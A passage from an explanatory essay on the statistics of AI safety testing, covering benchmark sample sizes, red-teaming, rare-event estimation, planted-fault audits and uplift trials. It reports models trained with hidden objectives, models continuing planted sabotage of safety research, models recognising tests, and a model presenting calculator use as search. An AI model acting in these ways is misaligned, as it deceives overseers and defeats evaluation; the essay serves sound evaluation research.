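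The 1% example is less useful than it looks, because a single failure in that case is also evidence of safety. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate about 2.6. Seeing just one failure therefore favours the safer model, though less strongly than seeing none. With 520 prompts and a safer model that has half the unacceptable rate, one failure favours the safer model whenever the unacceptable rate is above about 0.27%. Only between about 0.13% and 0.27% is a clean result stronger evidence for the safer model than one failure is for the less safe one.

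A failure that testers can reproduce is also strong evidence that the model can produce the harm at all. If the testing procedure has a 5% chance of reporting a failure when the model lacks the capability, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model has it by 20. Clean random trials, however many, don't give comparable evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a capable model that rarely fails would usually pass them too. But as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, finding one input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure occurs.

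### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur compared eight test suites with these requirements. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to cut the odds of false certification to a tenth at a harm rate of 1%. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep those odds below 5% at that rate. None has enough to do so at a harm rate of 0.1%, where a model would pass all 313 of StrongREJECT's prompts 73% of the time.

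The suites did worse at comparing models. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with a 0.5% rate. Power ranged from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for a set of 2,100 SafetyBench questions. HarmBench had 19% and AdvBench 23%. Statisticians commonly aim for 80%, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. When Kaur raised the higher harm rate to 8%, half the suites had enough power to detect a fall to 4%. A developer that reports a fall from 1% to 0.5% on one of these suites may be reporting chance variation, even if its upper limit on the harm rate is sound.

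The audit covers only the size of the suites, not the quality of their prompts. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight, based on published estimates that the paper calls sparse. Two of the suites don't try to elicit harmful replies at all. The XSTest prompts in the audit are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. The suite with the most power would therefore be of little use for measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers. Kaur acknowledges this difference and includes both because people cite all eight suites to support similar claims about release.

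Kaur also examined nine documents that developers published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials, so readers could not have applied even the rule of three to most of the others. The documents are too old to show whether recent reports are better.

### Prompts that repeat one another

All these calculations assume independent trials, but the authors of a benchmark often write many prompts from the same template. If a model refuses one request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse another that names a different bank. Statisticians adjust for such groups with the design effect:

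design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with ρ at 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the effective sample size about 153. The upper limit after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this use of the effective sample size is only a rough approximation. At the extreme, 520 prompts in 20 groups with identical results inside each group count as only 20 trials, and the limit is 14%.

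*Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to others. Under a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with almost 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16%. These figures measure similar wording rather than similar results, so they do not give ρ directly, but AdvBench's effective size is probably well below 520.

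*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) measured ρ on a different kind of benchmark, which tests advice on industrial maintenance. It had about 45 questions per rule, and ρ averaged 0.9, so its several thousand questions were worth about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this widened the margin of error for a typical score from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, too wide to separate the three leading models. This is an extreme case, because the questions were generated from a limited set of rules.

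Comparisons between models can be just as unreliable. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), separating the fourth- and fifth-ranked models required 432 questions if all were independent, but 13,621 after adjusting for groups of related questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that the usual corrections underestimate the uncertainty when a benchmark draws on only a few sources. Adding paraphrases of existing questions would not solve this, because the test would still lack variety.

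Sampling several responses to each prompt can cause a similar confusion. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts with a harmful response. If each of those four prompts produced one harmful response, 0.24% of all responses were harmful. If all five responses to each were harmful, the rate was 1.2%. The rate per response matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

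### Test prompts and ordinary traffic

A clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test, as Gaikwad's translated requests showed. The bound applies to real use only if the test prompts resemble real ones in the ways that affect the harm rate.

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, using one method based on wording and another based on meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, depending on the method, but only about 0.06 to the real messages.

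This shows that the two benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. That is expected, because they consist of requests a model should refuse, and most people ask chatbots about things like recipes or homework. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble the messages of people trying to cause harm. Kaur concedes this, and argues that the field needs a collection of real attacks more than larger benchmarks.

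A clean result may even be more reassuring for the average user because benchmark prompts differ from ordinary traffic. Suppose that one message in 1,000 resembles a benchmark prompt and that the others never produce harm. If at most 0.57% of replies to benchmark prompts are harmful, then at most about one message in 174,000 gets a harmful reply. However, a service that handles a billion messages could still give up to about 5,700 harmful replies.

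Test results depend on settings as well as prompts. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave one model the same prompt at two temperatures (a higher temperature makes replies more random). They observed no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A developer who tested only at 0.7 would have missed the harm the model produced at 1.0. Like Chouldechova and colleagues, Kaur treats a harm rate as a property of the whole test, not of the model alone.

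### Searching instead of sampling

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to red-teaming by replacing the harm rates with two success rates. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign finds the harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it reports the harm in an acceptably safe one. If n independent campaigns find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Matching that with a list of random prompts would take about 4,400 prompts if the unacceptable harm rate were 0.1% and the alternative 0.05%. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both gives no information, however high its attack success rate. (Whether attack success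 rates are comparable between studies is a separate problem.)

An effective search can therefore be more useful than thousands of extra prompts. For example, Petri succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, which had passed a fixed coding test. But that is one incident, and Kaur's success rates are hypothetical, chosen to show how the formula works. The comparison with 4,400 prompts also involves different pairs of hypotheses. A campaign that can distinguish a model it usually defeats from one it rarely defeats may be no better than a fixed list of prompts at distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

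Developers can estimate q₁ by running the same campaign on a model they know has the dangerous capability, an approach related to planted failures. The estimate will be too high if the tested model recognises the campaign as a test and hides what it can do. Estimating q₀ is harder, since it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptably safe. Testers also have to count a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the last reply, as a single campaign. A second campaign has to start again with another person or automated attacker that knows nothing of the first.

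Nazeri and colleagues show another way that a search can beat random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. They use the model's internal activations to guide a search towards harmful replies, then add up the probabilities of the different ones they find. If the classifier judging the replies is right, the sum is a guaranteed minimum for the harm rate on that prompt. A reply that would appear once in a million samples can count towards this minimum without anyone drawing a million samples. However, a search that finds nothing does not prove that the rate is zero, and each calculation covers only one prompt.

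### Attackers who keep trying

A low failure rate on random prompts may offer little protection against a determined attacker. If each attempt has an independent one in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and that many attempts are easy to automate. Real attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

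*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates the risk for tasks with several steps, using a published test in which two Gemini models had to complete a task with four milestones. The testers started each model ten times from a prepared position before each milestone, and every run failed. The researchers then asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

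The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning (185 by a more exact computer calculation), and 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An attempt is one try at one milestone. Forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 8.8% per milestone. At that rate, an agent that must pass all four milestones without a failure succeeds about once in 16,600 complete tries. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, and has nearly a 1% chance of getting them within ten attempts.

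Someone collecting dangerous information from a chatbot is more like the second agent, because a refusal doesn't erase the answers they already have. Even the figure of 10 holds only if an agent never does better in real use than it did from the prepared positions, can't skip a milestone or find another route, and doesn't improve with practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test can't check whether real use meets these conditions.

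### Rare harms and grave harms

Kaur's abstract describes current benchmarks as inadequate for "rare, catastrophic" harms, but the calculations show only that they are inadequate for rare harms, whatever their severity. A model that insults one user in 100,000 would be just as hard to certify as one that gives dangerous chemical advice at the same rate. Serious harms can also be common under the right test. Gemma 4 answered more than half of Karne's indirectly worded requests, a failure rate that a few dozen such prompts would reveal, although his set left out the most sensitive categories.

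Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons category falls below the boundary, because nobody has reliable figures for how often such failures occur. The paper therefore supports the critics' argument only conditionally. If a grave harm is also very rare in the test, a clean benchmark result is almost no evidence against it. The paper is a single-author preprint from a security firm, APIsec Research Labs, but its central conclusion rests on mathematics that anyone can check with a calculator. Kaur acknowledges that this mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. The assumed harm rates are much more open to dispute.

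The paper also defends benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. For harms that occur about once in 100 trials, a few hundred varied prompts can justify a substantial change of belief, and a developer can calculate in advance how many are needed. Reporting an upper limit takes no extra work, and the limit is valid for the tested prompts whatever the true rate, as long as the trials are independent and the scoring is accurate. Kaur credits adversarial testing with finding real vulnerabilities and leading to improvements.

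A developer can sometimes use a benchmark to study a rare harm by counting borderline replies as well as complete failures. Borderline replies are more common, so a test of ordinary size can measure how often they occur. Someone then has to estimate how often a borderline reply becomes a serious one, for instance by extrapolating from the worst results observed. If a harm is still too rare to test this way, Kaur wants developers to state that a clean result cannot certify that the harm is absent, and to name the other evidence they rely on.

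## Estimating the failures that testing has not found

A test that finds no failures sets an upper limit on the rate of a harm but doesn't estimate the rate, and the limit doesn't cover harms that nobody tested for. Researchers have three ways to estimate what testing has missed. They can extrapolate from near misses, use the failures already found to estimate how many kinds remain, or plant known faults and see how many an audit finds.

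| Method | What it needs | What it estimates | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation | Many responses to each test query, and a test for the harm | The rate of a harm too rare to observe directly | Real queries differ from test queries, or nobody has defined the harm |
| Counts of unseen types | A sorted list of the failures found so far | How many kinds of failure remain, or how often new ones will appear | The searchers share a blind spot |
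| Planted failures | A model or data stream with known faults | The share of faults that auditors find | Natural faults are harder to find than planted ones |

### Forecasting from near misses

A safety test often takes one response to each query and marks it as a pass or a fail. Two queries can both pass even though one would produce a harmful response once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it will show the behaviour in question.

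They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries that score at least ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then extend the line to find the score that one query in 100,000 would reach, even if the test set has only 1,000 queries.

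Suppose, to simplify, that the line passes through two points, with one query in 100 reaching an elicitation probability p of 0.001% and one in 1,000 reaching 0.1%. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by 0.6.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
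| 10,000 | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8.3% |

A test that took one response to each of 1,000 such queries would probably not find the harm. The forecast is that among 100,000 queries, at least one will produce the harm in about one of every twelve responses to that query.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests. It wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were.

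The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Fitting the ten highest scores still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake before a release, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fit to the ten highest scores.

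In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling. The same information in different words didn't count. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 full responses to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but a response can contain the keyword and still be useless.

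Jones and colleagues also applied the method to the case of users who mean no harm. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average. They concede that answers to multiple-choice questions might not match behaviour on open-ended tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise the same objection to questionnaires.

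The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. A service with a billion queries would need a forecast a thousand times larger still, and nobody has checked one that large. The forecast line is also fitted to just ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line. Finally, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when a model refuses.

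### Making rare responses common

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. The researchers gave five small models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals. The table compares the share of requests that got a harmful answer in the model's single most predictable response with the share that got at least one in 10,000 random responses.

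| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Taking 10,000 responses to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activations, take responses from the copy, and then correct for the fact that the copy gives harmful responses too often. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, q(x) is the probability that the copy gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate from k responses is

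harm rate ≈ (1/k) × [sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k responses]

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response once in a million tries and the copy gives it once in 100. The copy will give that response about ten times in 1,000 tries. Each counts as only 0.0001 of a response, because the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give it. The estimate is therefore 10 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the original model's actual rate. Finding the same response in the original model would take about a million tries.

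In their tests, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per query, which is too few to confirm rates much below one in 10,000.

The estimates varied greatly with wording. Another model, Grok-3, produced 25 rewrites of each request that were not designed to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated harm rate rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewrite. The rate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when someone else words the same request differently.

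Angell and colleagues then combined the two approaches by using their estimates to forecast the worst query in a set the model had not yet seen. The forecast was close, but the task was fairly easy. They split 7,725 rewritten requests at random, using 30% for the estimates and 70% for the check, so rewrites of the same request probably ended up in both sets. The second set was also only a little over twice the size of the first.

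Importance sampling for rare outputs of language models began with a much simpler problem, estimating how often a random input would make a very small model produce one particular token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran each model on about four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Their estimates used about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best, but it depends on finding an input that triggers the output. If the search finds none, the estimate will probably be zero.

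Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no such search. They fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated into the distribution's tail. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling. It might eventually help with triggers that no search can find. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate.

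Outsiders usually can't alter a commercial model's activations, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. It keeps the prompts with the worst results, makes variations that are at least as bad, and repeats the process until enough prompts reach a target severity. If each of three rounds keeps the worst 10% and 30 of the last 100 prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or three in 10,000. With as few as 200 prompts, the method produced estimates for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

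So far, Eshra and colleagues have applied this method to responses that are far too long or repeat themselves, which wastes computing power. Length suits the method because it rises gradually, which makes it possible to measure whether the search is getting closer. This would not be possible for a harm that is either present or absent. The prompts also come from random points in another model's vocabulary and may not resemble anything a person would type, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their probabilities as rates in real use.

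Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make the general case for such work in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, arguing that people now use language models on such a scale that events that never occurred during development are likely to become prominent after release. But developers can estimate an elicitation probability only for a harm they have already defined, because someone has to write the test that recognises it. Importance sampling also requires examples of the harm, which researchers need to build the unsafe copy. A developer worried about nerve agents can apply these methods to nerve agents specifically, which is an advantage over an average across all harms, but the methods can't reveal that a model has begun doing something nobody thought to define.

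### Kinds of failure that have appeared only once

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. If nearly every animal caught in the last week belonged to a species already on the list, there are probably few species left to find.

The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. Suppose a red team collects 1,000 failures and sorts them into types, and 40 of the types contain a single failure. (These numbers are invented, as are those for the two red teams below.) The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

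40 / 1,000 = 4%

If we removed one of the 1,000 failures at random, its type would be missing from the other 999 only if it was the sole example of that type. That is true of 40 of the 1,000. The next failure is in much the same position as the one removed, so the chance that its type is new is about 4%.

*STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, repeats an account by the statistician I. J. Good that Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. The paper applies the method to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds generated inputs to other software to try to make it fail. Each distinct way the software behaves counts as a species. If the fuzzer has found no error so far, the first error would be a new species, so the chance that the next input causes an error can't be higher than the chance that it reveals a new species. This limit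 covers only errors that the fuzzer can reach.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Böhme with seeing that testing is a form of discovery. It adds that engineers can estimate how the chance of a new discovery will fall if they keep testing. A developer could use that estimate to decide whether another month of red-teaming is worth the money.

For language models, the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst sorts failures into types. If the 40 single failures are merged into five broad types, each with more than one example, the estimate falls from 4% to zero although the model hasn't changed. The estimate also assumes that failures are drawn at random. Red-teamers who discover a trick tend to use it again, which makes a rare type look common and the estimate too low. If the organisers pay only for new tricks, repeats will be scarce and the estimate will be too high.

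Chance can also make the estimate wrong, even in a well-run exercise. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the Good-Turing estimate in a theory of why models state false things, gives a general limit on how far the true share of unseen types can differ from its average over many samples. With 1,000 findings, the limit guarantees only that, 95% of the time, the share will be less than about 5.5 percentage points above its average. If the estimate is 4%, the true share could therefore be considerably higher.

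### Faults that two teams both found

Capture-recapture, another method from ecology, uses the overlap between two independent searches. Suppose one red team finds 30 faults in a model, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the faults, then its 24 faults are 40% of the total:

total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 42 different faults (30 + 24 − 12), so 18 remain.

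*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the same approach for factory inspectors. It requires three counts: the defects that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. Here they are 18, 12 and 12. A developer with two red teams could produce these counts from records it already has, if the teams describe faults in a way that lets someone match them.

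The calculation assumes that a fault found by one team is no easier for the other team to find than any other fault. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 are hard, and each team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 30 faults on average (24 easy and six hard), and about 15 are on both lists. The estimate is 30 × 30 / 15, or 60 faults in total instead of 100. The teams have found 45 between them, so they would believe that 15 remained, when the true number is 55.

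The underestimate gets worse if there are faults that neither team can find. In the example with 12 shared faults, adding 40 that can only be found with a knowledge of virology neither team has would leave all three counts unchanged. The estimate would still be 18 unseen faults, but the actual number would be 58.

Shared blind spots seem likely in AI testing. Karne found that monitors from different makers tend to miss the same requests, and two red teams may well use the same attacking model or the same list of harms. A developer can reduce these blind spots by recruiting teams with different languages and professions, but dividing the work between them causes the opposite error. If one team looks only for cyberattacks and the other only for biological risks, they will find almost none of the same faults, and the estimate will be far too high.

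Neither method seems to be standard in AI red-teaming. However, two automated auditors, Petri and SURF, have searched the same Claude models for broken rules and found partly different violations. The overlap between their findings would give a rough estimate of how many broken rules both missed.

Even an exact count of unseen faults would not show how severe they are. Eighteen unseen faults might all be ways to make a model swear, or one of them might give users a working method for making a pathogen. An analyst could apply the calculation to severe faults alone, but the result could then depend on a single match. If two teams each found three severe faults, the estimated total would be nine if they had one fault in common and 4.5 if they had two.

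### Planting faults and seeing who finds them

A developer that plants faults in a model knows how many there are to find, so it can measure its auditors' recall directly. If it plants 20 faults and the auditors find 15, their recall on those faults is 75%. If they also find 30 natural faults and are equally good at finding both kinds, the model has about 40 natural faults, and about ten have not been found.

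Software engineers have long done this by making copies of a program, putting a deliberate fault in each, and checking which faults the tests catch. AI researchers can alter the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim. They taught it about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model went on to do whatever it had learned that reward models would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

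Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included studying its internal activations, questioning it and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

Three successes among four teams are too few to give a useful estimate of recall. Even if the teams had worked under identical conditions, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The difference in access is more informative, although it rests on only one team. Most outside researchers and regulators who test a commercial model have the same access as the fourth team.

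Human investigations of this kind are too slow to repeat hundreds of times, so Anthropic later gave the same model to an automated auditor (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, 2025). The auditor identified the hidden objective in 13% of single runs, and combining the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked.

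*AuditBench* also offers some evidence on whether planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. Its automated auditor did better on models that had learned a behaviour from artificial documents describing it than on models that had learned it from examples of it. How a fault gets into a model therefore affects how easily an auditor finds it. Natural faults arise in yet another way, so a recall figure from one kind of planted fault can't be assumed to apply to them.

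I would not assume that either planted or natural faults are harder to find overall. Planted faults may be easier because each is usually a single, coherent behaviour that a researcher could describe in a sentence, and the auditors know that there is something to find. A natural fault may appear only in an odd combination of circumstances, and the auditors may give up early because the model seems fine. But researchers often train their models to conceal the planted behaviour, and many natural faults are easy to see once somebody looks.

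UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a test that plants the fault in a task's history instead of in the model. A separate model writes a history in which an AI agent has begun to sabotage safety research, and the tested model takes over from there. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the four started sabotage in tests without a planted history.

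The planted history makes a rare event common enough to study, much as the unsafe copy does in importance sampling, but here the result isn't corrected afterwards. Nobody knows how often a model in real use would inherit a half-finished act of sabotage, so the 7% can't be converted into a rate of real sabotage.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. That assumption may fail if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways.

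| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The top row measures what the model can recognise when asked, often from obvious clues such as exam-style wording. It doesn't show whether the model noticed while doing the task. The other two rows come closer to measuring that, but they miss any recognition the model doesn't write down. The true rate of spontaneous recognition could therefore be well below 99% and still above the rates in the lower rows.

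UK AISI likewise found that all four Claude models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted. It can't rule out that they behaved better for that reason, which weakens the finding that none of them started any sabotage.

If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, tail extrapolation starts from elicitation probabilities that are too low. Suppose a query has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response in real use but a 0.001% chance in anything that looks like a test. Sampling more responses in the test would only measure the 0.001% more precisely, and importance sampling would only estimate that same figure from fewer responses.

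Estimates of unseen failure types miss failures that occur only in real use, because tests never record them. The Good-Turing estimate falls towards zero as familiar failures repeat, even if failures specific to real use remain. Two teams whose tests are equally easy for the model to detect will miss the same failures. Planted failures measure recall only for faults that stay active during an audit. If auditors find 90% of those faults, but half of a model's natural faults disappear whenever it detects a test, the auditors will find about 45% of the natural faults.

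One remedy is to test models on real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe a method in which OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. A grading model then checks for misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

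The simulation also produces forecasts that OpenAI can check after release. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical forecast of how often a kind of misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. The gap arose mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

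Calculator hacking is also a small test of recall on a natural fault. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's automated audit detected it when later run on a simulation of that release. But this was a single, relatively common fault that OpenAI already knew about.

The simulation can miss the gravest harms if they are rare enough. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but would happen about 100 times in a service with a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, a form of importance sampling. The developer would first need some idea of which conversations those are, and old conversations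 may contain none that trigger a failure made possible by a new model's abilities.

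## Measuring consequences instead of outputs

Most safety tests count outputs that look harmful. But an output does damage only if someone uses it successfully, and it adds to the danger only if that person could not have managed as well without it.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Instructions for growing a pathogen may look alarming but only repeat what is already in a library, while a dull answer about a failed experiment may supply what the attacker was missing. Guerra says the risk of the whole process is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of its parts.

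### Trials with a control group

Uplift is how much more a person achieves at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends measuring it under three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working alone, and people working with the system. The condition without people shows whether they contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. The main result is a ratio:

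U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which the framework treats as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, that warning could easily be false. If all ten people in a control group fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%. U also doesn't show how large the danger is, because a rise in the success rate from one in a million to five in a million gives the same U as a rise from 10% to 50%.

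Overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so the framework calls for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. When a trial finds no significant difference, the researchers should also test whether the result rules out an uplift of that size.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need a substitute task. Under the framework, they would score tasks on features such as the expertise and materials required, then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They can check this for pairs of harmless tasks, but they can't check whether uplift on a harmless task predicts uplift on making a real weapon.

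### The novice biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. The participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

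The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the control group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

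Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the interval excludes a fivefold increase, the example in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Whether the trial was large enough depends on how much uplift would be dangerous, and for a weapon that could kill thousands, a doubling might be dangerous.

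Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

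The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help, not how well safeguards would have blocked that help. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added in the last weeks. The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026 and no evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. The trial also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

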